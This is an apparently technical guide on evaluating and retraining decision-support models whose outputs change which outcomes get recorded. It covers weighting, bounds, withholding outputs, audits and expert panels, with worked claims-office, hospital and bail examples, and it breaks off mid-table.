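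Overall accuracy among the referred claims is 35 out of 50, or 70 per cent, which matches the model's true accuracy only by luck. Corbin and colleagues also found accuracy unchanged in their last two patterns, and explain that this happened only because their model did equally well on "yes" and "no" cases. If the claims model were right on 60 per cent of bad claims and 80 per cent of good ones, its true accuracy would still be 70 per cent, but its accuracy among the referred claims would be 64 per cent.

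Good calibration on the logged cases is not reassuring either, because a model fitted to those cases will match them well even if its risk estimates for everyone else are wrong. Those errors matter again when the office retrains the model.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

So far, the outcomes in the log have been accurate but incomplete. In other kinds of work, people prevent the outcome by acting on a correct warning, so the log records the warning as a false alarm. This happens in a hospital that treats patients in response to alerts, but not in the claims office, where an investigation reveals whether the company owed the money and doesn't change it.

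Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors responding to alerts from a published model that uses health records. If a flagged patient had gone untreated in the real data, the simulation sometimes added a treatment, which sometimes prevented the bad outcome. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, below the 0.5 of random guessing, even though its predictions had not changed.

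Their correction estimates how often flagged patients would have had the bad outcome if the hospital had not been using the model. Write D for the outcome as recorded, D₀ for what would have happened without the model, and A for an alert. The quantity wanted is P(D₀ | A), the positive predictive value free of the model's own influence. Patients either trigger an alert or don't, so

P(D₀) = P(D₀ | A) P(A) + P(D₀ | no alert) P(no alert)

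If the model affects care only through its alerts, patients without one fare the same as they would have done anyway, and P(D₀ | no alert) equals the recorded P(D | no alert). The model's causal effect on the outcome, CE(M), is P(D) − P(D₀), so P(D₀) can be replaced by P(D) − CE(M). Rearranging gives

P(D₀ | A) = [P(D) − CE(M) − P(D | no alert) P(no alert)] ÷ P(A)

The recorded rate P(D) also splits into patients with and without alerts. Subtracting the part without alerts leaves P(D | A) P(A), and the expression becomes

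P(D₀ | A) = P(D | A) − CE(M) ÷ P(A)

CE(M) is negative when the model prevents harm, so the correction raises the recorded figure. The model can help or harm only those patients whose treatment it changes. Ansari and colleagues therefore estimate CE(M) by taking the average effect of treatment on patients treated after deployment, multiplying it by the share of patients treated, and subtracting the same product for the period before deployment.

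In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients, and 200 of them trigger an alert. Of those 200, 40 deteriorate, so the alerts appear to be right 20 per cent of the time. Another 40 deteriorate among the 800 patients without an alert. Since the model arrived, the share of patients treated has risen from 10 to 22 per cent, and treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 50 percentage points in both periods. Then

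CE(M) = (−0.5 × 0.22) − (−0.5 × 0.10) = −0.06

P(D₀ | A) = 0.20 + 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50

Half of the alerts correctly predicted deterioration, and doctors prevented it in 60 of those 100 patients. This also lowers the measured sensitivity. In the records, 40 of the 80 patients who deteriorated had an alert, or 50 per cent. If doctors had not acted on the alerts, it would have been 100 of 140, or 71 per cent. Either way, 95 per cent of patients without an alert stay well.

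A larger simulation by Ansari and colleagues, with a million patients and 100 clinicians, produced biases of similar size. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, recorded sensitivity was off by about 40 per cent of its true value and positive predictive value by about 65 per cent. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values.

In a simulation, though, the researchers choose how well treatment works. A hospital must estimate this from records in which doctors treat the sickest patients most often, and if the records don't fully capture how sick those patients were, treatment looks less effective than it is. An error of b in the estimated effect shifts the corrected positive predictive value by b times the rise in the share treated, divided by the share of patients with alerts. If the hospital in the example estimated the benefit at 40 percentage points instead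 of 50, its corrected value would be 44 per cent rather than 50 per cent.

This error nearly disappears if the total amount of treatment can't rise, as in a full intensive care unit where alerts only change who gets a bed. That holds only if the hospital misjudges the effect of treatment by the same amount before and after the alerts are introduced, which is doubtful when they have changed who gets treated.

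The step about patients without alerts can also fail. Doctors who take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe may treat that patient less, and some of these patients will then deteriorate because of the model. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

### Weighting the cases with outcomes

When outcomes are missing and not altered, inverse probability weighting is the usual first repair. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, warn that evaluating a model only on cases with outcomes can be highly misleading, especially about differences between groups. To apply the weights to accuracy, let π be a case's chance of having a known outcome, and let c be 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

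weighted accuracy = Σ(c ÷ π) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ π)

with both sums taken over the cases with outcomes.

Suppose the office receives 800 small claims and 200 large ones. Handlers refer 10 per cent of the small claims and half of the large ones, choosing at random within each size. Investigators find that the model was right on 72 of the 80 small claims referred and 60 of the 100 large ones. The raw accuracy is 132 out of 180, or 73 per cent. The weighted calculation counts each small claim ten times and each large one twice, which gives (720 + 120) ÷ 1,000, or 84 per cent. The raw figure was too low because the model is less accurate on large claims, which made up more than half of the claims investigated but only a fifth of the total.

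In practice the evaluator has to estimate the chances of referral and may get them wrong. If the office believed that handlers referred 20 per cent of small claims, the weighted figure would fall to 80 per cent. A more robust version also uses ĉ, a prediction of how likely each output is to be right, and averages the following over every claim, with z equal to 1 if the outcome is known and 0 otherwise:

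ĉ + (z ÷ π)(c − ĉ)

Every claim contributes its prediction, and claims with an outcome also contribute a weighted correction for the prediction's error. If ĉ is 0.9 for small claims and 0.6 for large ones, the estimate is 84 per cent even with the wrong referral rate. It is also 84 per cent if the referral rates are right but ĉ is a useless 0.5 for every claim. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses an estimator of this form and fits the predictions for each case on data that exclude that case.

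Neither version corrects the bias when handlers use information that isn't in the log. Suppose the claims office's original 100 claims all look alike on paper, and outcomes are known only for accepted outputs. Every claim then has the same 62 per cent chance of a known outcome, so every accepted output gets the same weight, and the weighted accuracy is still 90 per cent, 20 points too high. Lenders sometimes fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions instead, but predictions learned from the same accepted cases have the same error.

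Weights can also become very large. If handlers refer one claim in 200 of some kind, one finding by an investigator represents 200 claims and can move an estimate for 1,000 claims by 20 percentage points. Corbin and colleagues recovered the true figures in all five of their patterns, but they had set the chances themselves, including those that depended on the outcome. For real alerts, they advise against estimating how likely clinicians are to follow one, because that probably depends on things missing from the records. Randomised withholding avoids this problem by fixing the chances in advance.

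### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Workers who handle similar cases often differ in how many outcomes their decisions reveal. A lenient judge, for example, releases defendants whom a strict judge would hold, which shows how those defendants behave after release. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses these differences, and tested it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method allows for judges who act on information the model lacks.

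Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. To compare the model with the strict judge at the same release rate, the evaluator ranks the lenient judge's 90 by the model's risk score and removes the 20 riskiest. The court knows whether the remaining 70 returned because they were all released. If 8 of them failed to return, using the model would have led to 8 failures per 100 defendants, compared with 12 for the strict judge.

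The comparison requires cases to be assigned to judges at random. If the court sends serious cases to the strict judge, that judge will have more failures at any release rate. In a claims office, the handler who refers the most claims corresponds to the lenient judge, but a manager may give that handler all the suspicious claims. Before using the method, the evaluator should check that recorded facts such as claim size and type are similar across handlers. Similar averages don't prove that assignment was random, but large differences rule it out. The judges must also affect the outcome only through their release decisions. If the lenient judge also arranges reminder calls, more of those defendants will return, and the evaluator will wrongly credit the model.

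Contraction doesn't measure what the ten people the lenient judge held would have done, and in effect assumes that the model would have held them too. If the model would have released four of them in place of four others, and all four had failed to return, the total could be as high as 12, erasing the model's advantage. The method therefore works best when the most lenient reviewer is very lenient. It also works better when that reviewer has handled many cases. Here, a difference of 4 failures among 100 defendants could easily be chance, but the same rates among 1,000 defendants per judge would be fairly convincing.

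*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic and develops the same idea more formally. It treats the assignment of reviewers as an instrumental variable, which affects whether an outcome is observed but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

Studies that use judges in this way often assume that all reviewers rank cases in the same order, so that a stricter judge detains everyone a more lenient one would. Claims handlers could easily violate this assumption, for example if one distrusts flood claims and another distrusts theft claims, so that neither is stricter across all claims.

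### Bounds on accuracy

An evaluator who can't defend any of these assumptions can still calculate how high or low the accuracy could be. In the earlier example of 100 claims, outcomes are known only for the 62 accepted outputs, of which the model got 56 right and 6 wrong. If it was wrong on all 38 overridden outputs, its accuracy is 56 per cent, and if it was right on all of them, 94 per cent. The range is 38 points wide because 38 per cent of the claims have no known outcome, so more data with the same share missing won't narrow it.

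Writing r for the share of overridden outputs that were right shows what any single estimate assumes:

accuracy = 56% + 38% × r

The misleading figure of 90 per cent is correct only if the model was right as often when the handler overrode it as when the handler accepted it. An evaluator with good reason to think that handlers are right in at least half of their disagreements with the model can assume that r is at most 0.5, which narrows the range for accuracy to 56–75 per cent. The true value of r here is 14 out of 38, or 0.37. Stating the assumed range of r lets readers challenge it.

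*Model Evaluation in the Dark* proposes filling in the missing outcomes many times and reporting the spread of results. In its experiments, the spread generally had the right location and shape, even when missingness depended on the outcome. But a new workplace can't confirm from its own log that the same would hold there, because the accepted outputs would look the same whether r was 0 or 1.

The range is wider in the office's ordinary log, which records outcomes only for referred claims. When half of the claims are bad, the model was right on 35 of the 50 referred claims, so its accuracy lies between 35 and 85 per cent. If the office assigns claims at random, comparing handlers can narrow the range. Suppose one handler refers 60 claims in 100, and the model is right on 48 and wrong on 12. Another handler refers 50 in 100, and the model is right on 30 and wrong on 20. The first handler's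 claims put the accuracy between 48 and 88 per cent, and the second's put it between 30 and 80. Since both samples come from the same pool, the accuracy must lie between 48 and 80 per cent.

D'Amour explains that pooling decision-makers like this gives tighter bounds on an automated system's performance than comparing it with only the most lenient one, the approach suggested in *The Selective Labels Problem*. But with small samples or many decision-makers, choosing the tightest bounds will partly select for chance results and make the range too narrow. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers* gives the conditions under which several decision-makers are enough to determine a model's error rate exactly, and derives bounds for when they aren't.

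### Comparisons that need fewer outcomes

Often the office wants to know whether the model is more accurate than its handlers. This takes fewer outcomes than measuring the accuracy of either. When the model and the handler give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the office needs outcomes only for the cases where they disagree.

In the ordinary log with half of the claims bad, the handler referred 19 claims that the model would have paid. Investigators found that the handler was right on 12 of these and the model on 7. The handler paid another 19 that the model would have referred, and nobody knows who was right about those. The model could therefore be anywhere from 24 points less accurate than the handler to 14 points more accurate. The model is actually 10 points less accurate. Each unknown case can move the difference by two points, because either the handler or the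 model is right and the other is wrong. D'Amour gives the general width of this range as (1 + ℓ) times the share of such cases, where ℓ is the weight given to one kind of error relative to the other. With equal weights, ℓ is 1 and the width is 2 × 19, or 38 points.

Whether handlers decide better with the model's output than without it is a different question, and it can be answered exactly if chance determined whether they saw the output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves this. Suppose that out of every 1,000 claims, handlers without the model refer 200 bad claims and 100 good ones, and handlers with it refer 240 bad and 80 good. Unnecessary referrals fall by 20. If B of every 1,000 claims are bad, the number of bad claims paid falls from B − 200 to B − 240. B is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups,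 apart from chance, so the reduction is 40. Handlers with the model therefore make 60 fewer errors per 1,000 claims, although the total number of errors is still unknown.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk assessment for a random subset of bail hearings. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 per cent of hearings without the assessment and about 75 per cent with it, but the assessment made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. They could calculate only bounds on the error rate of the recommendation alone, but these were narrow enough to show that it would have made more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It would have imposed cash bail on too many people who posed no problem. The method assumes that the assessment affects defendants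 only through the judge's decision, so it would fail if judges told defendants their scores and this changed the defendants' behaviour.

Even without randomisation or any assumption about why outcomes are missing, some comparisons between two algorithms have a definite answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a test for yes-or-no outcomes that fills in every missing outcome with the current algorithm's prediction, the assumption most favourable to that algorithm. If an alternative still does better, it does better whatever the missing outcomes are.

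Suppose the claims model outputs "pay" for all 100 claims involving burst pipes. Handlers referred 60 of them, and investigators found that 55 were bad and 5 good. Even if the other 40 were all good, "pay" was right on only 45 claims and "refer" would have been right on 55, so switching to "refer" would raise accuracy on these claims by at least 10 points. The full test in *Identification and Inference* checks whether any alternative is more accurate for each of two groups of people without widening the gap between their shares of favourable decisions.

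This approach still needs some outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, so it can't help with applicants like LendingClub's low scorers, none of whom received a loan. The paper shows that the log determines each group's accuracy exactly, through the weighting described above, when the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing and every type of case has some chance of an outcome. The data can contradict the second condition but can't establish the first.

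## Collecting the outcomes that the log lacks

Weights and bounds use only the outcomes already in the log, so an organisation that wants a firmer answer has to collect more. It can hide the model's output in randomly chosen cases, ask workers for their own answer before they see the output, or investigate a sample of the outputs they rejected or ignored. If nobody can ever observe the outcome, the organisation can ask experts to estimate it. Little has been published about experience with live systems, at least in medicine. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for peer-reviewed studies of medical AI after its development. They included only 18 studies and describe the direct evidence from live use as limited.

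### Hiding a random share of outputs

Randomised withholding means hiding the model's output in a random share of cases, so that their outcomes are recorded without its influence. Corbin and colleagues simulated this for models that flag unnecessary laboratory tests. Doctors order many blood tests whose results are easy to predict. When the model is nearly certain that a result will be normal or that it will be abnormal, an alert advises the doctor not to order the test. If the doctor follows the advice, there is no result to check the prediction against.

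The researchers trained models for three blood tests on records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics, then tried each model on 10,000 results from 2020. Because they knew all these results, they could imitate the alerts by deleting the results of flagged tests and compare measured performance with true performance. They measured performance by the AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections), which here is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen abnormal test a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

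The measured AUROC fell up to 20 per cent below the true value because the alerts removed the easy cases. A patient with a 98 per cent chance of an abnormal result and one with a 3 per cent chance are easy to rank. Without such patients, the log contains mostly people whose chances are closer to 50 per cent, and even a good model will often rank them in the wrong order. Corbin and colleagues warn that a data science team could scrap a successful model because of this underestimate.

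Their remedy is to hide a random 5 per cent of alerts. The doctor then orders the test as planned and the result reaches the log. Each of these tests stands for 20 flagged tests (1 ÷ 0.05), while each unflagged test counts once. With these weights, the estimate recovered the true AUROC whatever the confidence threshold for alerts. The method discards the results of tests that doctors ordered despite an alert, because the hospital knows the chance that an alert is hidden but not the chance that a doctor overrides one.

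In an invented example, a model flags 10,000 tests, the hospital hides the alert for 500 of them, and the model is right on 400 of those 500 (80 per cent). The number of hidden alerts determines how precisely the hospital knows the model's accuracy on all flagged tests:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.035

The accuracy is therefore 80 per cent, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. Hiding only 1 per cent of alerts would leave 100 outcomes and a margin of almost 8 points. Halving the 3.5-point margin would take 2,000 hidden alerts. An organisation that flags 100 cases a week and hides 5 per cent of them would need nearly two years to collect 500 outcomes, so a small organisation has to hide a larger share or accept a wider margin.

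Withholding the model's output works well for laboratory tests because the doctor has already decided to order the test, and the result follows unless an alert interrupts the order. But withholding removes only the model's influence on which outcomes appear, and the worker's influence remains. In the claims office, the handler would still pay some claims without an investigation, and nobody would learn whether those payments were mistakes.

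### Telling workers that an output is hidden

Workers may behave differently when they know that the AI has an answer and isn't showing it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), an online study of 259 clinicians from nine American states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they rated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each contributing, and chose treatments.

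The first three cases had no AI predictions. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions. The remaining 134 saw most of them, but the researchers replaced those they had picked as likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you". Only about 10 per cent of the replaced predictions were correct. Clinicians in this group first had to confirm they understood that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

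The table covers only the conditions for which the model was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed as present | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought accuracy almost back to the level without AI, but clinicians made different mistakes. They missed more treatments than they had without AI, and the increase was statistically significant. They also missed more diagnoses, but that increase could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the condition was absent, despite the check on their understanding. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn clinicians' attention to the patient's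 other possible conditions.

The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference. The researchers also hid predictions because they were bad, whereas randomised withholding hides good and bad ones alike. Experience with such tools may matter too. Missed treatments rose from 35 to 37 per cent among the 78 clinicians who had used them in practice and from 30 to 43 per cent among the other 181, but the study was too small to test that difference. Still, an evaluator can't assume that people who know the AI is abstaining will work as they would without it.

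When a system withholds an output, people may try to guess why. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) lists several reasons a real system might abstain, including its own uncertainty, the difficulty of the task and the characteristics of the user. In that experiment, the AI withheld advice on two of eight tasks without following any single rule of this kind, so that participants' reactions would not depend on the rule. An employer can tell staff that chance alone decides which outputs the system hides, but Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that an explanation may not be enough.

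### Hiding outputs silently

Silent withholding means hiding the model's output without telling the worker. It is easiest with alerts, because a doctor who sees no alert can't tell whether the system hid one or never raised one. But doctors who rely on alerts may take their absence as reassurance and look less carefully than they would have before the model arrived. In the claims office, handlers would notice a missing output at once, because every claim normally comes with one.

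Switching the model off for whole teams comes closer to showing how people work without it, because nobody on those teams expects an output. The price is precision. Cases handled by one team tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per team and ρ is the share of the variation between cases that comes from differences between teams. With 500 cases from ten teams and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 3.45. The 500 cases are then worth about 145 independent ones, and the 3.5-point margin widens to 6.5 points.

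Hiding good advice can also hurt people. Hiding a laboratory alert usually leads only to an unnecessary blood test, but hiding a warning about a dangerous illness could delay treatment. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual defence of medical trials doesn't apply once a model is established. That defence relies on uncertainty about which treatment is better. If evidence shows that the model helps patients, that uncertainty is gone, and if the model doesn't help, there is no case for using it.

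They argue that withholding scores from some patients is justified because it helps later patients. If doctors act on every score, the records no longer show the risk that patients would face without the model, and updated scores can become less accurate for everyone. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) makes a similar argument. It rejects using patients who received a score but no treatment instead of withholding scores, because doctors chose whom to leave untreated and those patients may differ from the rest. The argument for withholding scores fails where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score.

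Chislett and colleagues compare the ethics of withholding two models' predictions. SPARRA predicts a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. Family doctors weigh the score alongside many other factors, so withholding it is unlikely to cause serious or immediate harm and may be defensible even without consent. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, which can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues would consider withholding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

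Asking for consent also creates a statistical problem, because people who volunteer probably differ from those who don't. Randomising by whole hospital or district treats neighbours alike but makes a patient's care depend on where they live. Secretly withholding scores is also hard to reconcile with a doctor's duty to be truthful, since patients may reasonably expect the doctor to have seen their score, and the secrecy could damage trust in the health system. An organisation can reduce the secrecy by publishing the scheme's purpose and the share of outputs it hides, without identifying individual cases. It should also protect staff from blame for missing something that a hidden alert would have caught.

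Withholding a tool is easiest to justify before it becomes standard care, when nobody yet knows whether it helps. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups start using the tool at different times, in random order. Each group serves as a comparison until it starts, and every group eventually gets the tool. Chislett and colleagues cite such a trial in Welsh general practice, of a model that predicts emergency admissions.

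### Asking for the worker's answer first

An organisation can learn what workers think without the model, and still let them use it, if the software records their answer before displaying the output. The evaluator can then see which outputs contradicted the worker and whether the worker switched, as the test for warranted selectivity requires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software that hides the AI's panel until the accountant has entered an estimate, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. In the experiment for *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants reported their confidence before and after the AI's advice. A change in confidence can reveal the AI's influence even when the decision stays the same.

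If the answer is a number, the evaluator can measure how far the output moved it:

weight given to the AI = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A handler who values some water damage at £2,000, sees the AI's figure of £3,000 and settles on £2,500 has given the AI a weight of 0.5. A log that compared only the last two figures would record an override, although the output raised the payment by £500. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts in pathology, the average weight was 0.51. The AI's advice pulled the experts' estimates towards it whether following it would have made them better or worse. (The formula doesn't work when the first answer equals the AI's.)

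Asking workers for their own answer before they see the AI's can change their final answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings with the image, and others saw them only after entering a provisional diagnosis. The second group took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when it differed from the AI's findings. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those cases, and they rated the AI as less useful.

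The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so ignoring it reduced accuracy, but only slightly, because the radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start also followed its mistakes. The study had few participants and deliberately included many difficult images, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. An organisation that starts requiring workers to record an answer before seeing the AI's should still expect its acceptance rate to fall.

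A sensible compromise is to ask workers for a first answer, before they see the model's output, in a random tenth of cases. Comparing final decisions in those cases with the rest shows how much being asked changes behaviour. Workers may also type anything to reveal the output. If claims handlers are right on 80 per cent of claims when the model is off, but only 65 per cent of their first answers are right when they know an output is coming, many of those answers are probably not serious attempts. Even a careful first answer is only an opinion, so the evaluator still needs the outcome.

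### Auditing rejected and ignored outputs

In an audit, investigators examine a random sample of the cases that would otherwise have no outcome. From its ordinary log, the claims office could tell only that the model's accuracy was between 35 and 85 per cent, because nobody investigated paid claims. Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims in the same proportions as before. Investigators examine the 5,000 referred claims and find that the model was right on 3,500. Handlers pay the other 5,000, of which 1,900 are paid against the model's advice and 3,100 in line with it.

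The office then sends investigators to 200 randomly chosen claims from each group of paid claims. They find that the model was right on 74 of the 200 where the handler had overridden it and on 181 of the 200 where the handler had agreed. Scaling up each sample to the size of its group gives

accuracy = (3,500 + 1,900 × 0.37 + 3,100 × 0.905) ÷ 10,000 = 70%

With 400 investigations, the office has replaced a range 50 points wide with an estimate that has a margin of error of about 2 points. It needed both samples because an audit of overrides alone would have missed the errors that the model and the handlers shared, which turned up in 19 of the 200 accepted payments.

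Investigators should visit soon, before the flooded kitchen has dried out. They should not know what the model or the handler decided, since knowing either decision could influence their finding in a doubtful case.

Hospitals have long audited the medication alerts that doctors override, usually by reading patients' records. For *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers examined 300 randomly chosen overrides of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, 200 from prescribers who often overrode warnings and 100 from the others. A researcher extracted the facts of each case, a physician reviewed them, and a third person helped to settle disagreements. The reviewers' agreement was very high (kappa 0.93). A sample that favours frequent overriders is good for finding bad habits, but the evaluator has to weight it before estimating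 an overall rate.

Auditors also have to judge separately whether an alert followed the software's rules and whether the doctor was right to override it for that patient. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, reviewers at two Saudi hospitals made these judgments in that order. An alert can be correct about a drug's usual risk and still be poor advice for a patient with no safer option. An audit that checks only whether the override was right would count such an alert as a software fault.

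The log's labels need checking as well. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* studied an emergency department where the software inferred overrides from what the doctor did next. It counted a warning about two interacting drugs as overridden if the doctor ordered both. A doctor and a nurse then reviewed 20 alerts of each type, for both overridden and other orders, to check whether these rules had classified them correctly.

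Some cases will remain unclear. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* added a category for cases that reviewers couldn't decide, because the system it examined didn't collect reasons for overrides. The evaluator shouldn't just drop these cases. If reviewers find 180 of 300 overrides justified and 60 unjustified, and can't decide on the other 60, the justified share lies between 60 and 80 per cent.

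An audit can't recover an outcome that the decision prevented, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid a loan. A lender could find out by approving a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses from any defaults, but many organisations can't reverse their decisions in this way.

### Expert panels for outcomes nobody can observe

When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient because they expect no recovery, nobody can learn whether the patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how to evaluate predictions for such patients. Of 2,497 people in a coma after a cardiac arrest, 1,429 had no usable outcome. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological outlook. The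 other 562 suffered organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could see whether they would recover.

Shen and colleagues used experts' estimates in place of the missing outcomes. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) had collected the estimates from 38 specialists for *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. Groups of three or four reviewed each patient's history, brain images and other test results by video. After asking questions, each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven ranges, from no chance to more than 50 per cent.

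Experts spent 1,032 hours reviewing 1,431 patients, or about 43 minutes per patient. In 47.9 per cent of cases, they disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was at least 1 per cent, a threshold that earlier research had found important to clinicians. Averaging their estimates would hide such disagreements. Elmer and colleagues suggest that the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates might give a credible range.

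The researchers also showed the experts 34 cases again at least a year later, and the experts' answers barely changed. In another test, they included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chances at 25 per cent or less. This shows that experts can recognise patients who go on to recover with treatment, but it can't show whether they are right about those whose treatment stopped. The experts knew that those patients had died, and they had gained their experience in a field where withdrawing treatment hides which predictions were too pessimistic.

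Shen and colleagues therefore reported results for known outcomes and expert estimates separately. For the 1,068 patients with known outcomes, they reported the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always predicts 50 per cent scores 0.25. For the other patients, they reported the average gap between the model's prediction and the experts' average estimate. The table compares three versions of one neural network. The researchers trained the first only on known outcomes and adjusted the other two to fit the experts' estimates, while giving more weight to patients known to have done badly.

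| Version | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate adjustment | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong adjustment | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three versions are equally good by AUROC, which depends only on the order in which they rank patients, but their probabilities are very different. The first version gave patients without a usable outcome far better chances than the experts did. The last came close to the experts' estimates by lowering its predictions for almost everyone, including patients who recovered, and its Brier score was worse than that from predicting 50 per cent for every patient.

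None of this shows which version is right about the patients whose outcomes are missing. Closer agreement with experts would be an improvement if the experts were right, but if they were too pessimistic, the model would be too. Evaluators should always report agreement with a panel and accuracy as separate scores.

### What the log should hold

All four methods depend on details that ordinary logs often omit. The following fields would let a later evaluator use their results.

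| Field | What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown or hidden | Whether and when the worker could see the output, and the chance that the system would hide it | Weighting withheld cases correctly |
| Number of attempts | Every run for the same case, with its output | Measuring the success of first drafts |
| Unaided judgement | The worker's answer and confidence before seeing the output, or a note that nobody asked | Separating agreement from influence |
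| Final decision | The decision itself, and not just "accepted" or "overridden" | Checking how the software classifies overrides |
| Reason for override | A choice from a short list, with room for a comment | Interpreting disagreements and planning audits |
| Source of the outcome | Routine follow-up, audit, withheld case, expert estimate or none | Keeping opinions apart from observed outcomes |

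Recorded reasons for overrides need the most caution, because a busy worker may pick the first item on the list or the one that sounds most defensible. There is little direct evidence of how often recorded reasons are true. The audit of kidney warnings compared how often overrides were appropriate for each stated reason. This can show which reasons tend to accompany good decisions, but not whether the stated reason was the real one.

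Other records can sometimes be used to check the reason a worker gives for an override. If a handler enters "customer explained by phone", the telephone system should show a call. If 30 of 100 sampled entries have no matching call, the office shouldn't use that reason to explain its overrides until it knows why the calls are missing. An optional reason field will have more gaps than a compulsory one, but workers won't have to accept an output to avoid filling it in.

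## Retraining on feedback shaped by workers' choices

Misreading a log during evaluation produces a wrong figure, but retraining on the same log builds the mistake into the next model. That model then influences the decisions recorded in the next log. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs shape its successor's training data.

### Two training sets from the same claims

Suppose the model is right on 70 of the claims office's 100 claims and the handler on 80, but the office has no outcome data. The engineers then have to use the handler's decisions as labels. They can train the next model on all 100 decisions, or only on the 62 where the handler and the model agreed. Keeping only the agreements looks prudent because those labels are right more often.

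| Training set | Number of labels | Labels that are right | Labels that contradict the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 100 | 80 (80%) | 38 |
| Agreements only | 62 | 56 (90%) | 0 |

But every agreed label matches the old model's output, so the old model has no errors on these labels for training to correct. The engineers threw away 38 claims, 24 with good corrections from the handler and 14 with bad ones.

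Suppose the old model outputs "pay" for every claim with a handwritten invoice, when the right answer is always "refer". Handlers refer 80 of 100 such claims and pay 20. A new model trained on all these decisions gets 80 "refer" labels and 20 "pay" labels, so it learns to refer. If it is trained only on decisions that match the old model's output, it gets just the 20 "pay" labels. Dropping the other 80 gives these claims less weight relative to other types, which may shift a model that has to compromise between types of claim, but none of the remaining labels shows that the old output was wrong.

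The same example shows that a model can become more accurate than the people who labelled its data. Handlers got a fifth of the handwritten invoices wrong, but a model that learns their most common decision gets all of them right. This works when the mistakes are scattered at random among similar claims. If the same forgeries fool every handler, the new model will repeat the mistake. Labels that are 80 per cent right can therefore improve a model that is 70 per cent right, but the new model's accuracy also depends on how the labelling mistakes are distributed.

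If investigators examine the 38 claims where the handler overrode the model, they will correct the 14 bad overrides and raise the share of correct labels in the larger set from 80 to 94 per cent. The remaining 6 errors are claims that both the model and the handler got wrong, and only an audit of the claims where they agreed would find them.

### Choosing a successor

The log can also lead the office to pick the wrong model. Suppose the engineers have built two candidates. One is an exact copy of the handler, and the other is right on 95 per cent of claims, with errors independent of everyone else's. The better candidate matches the handler's decision when both are right or both are wrong:

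0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

| Model | True accuracy | Score against all the handler's decisions | Score on accepted outputs only |
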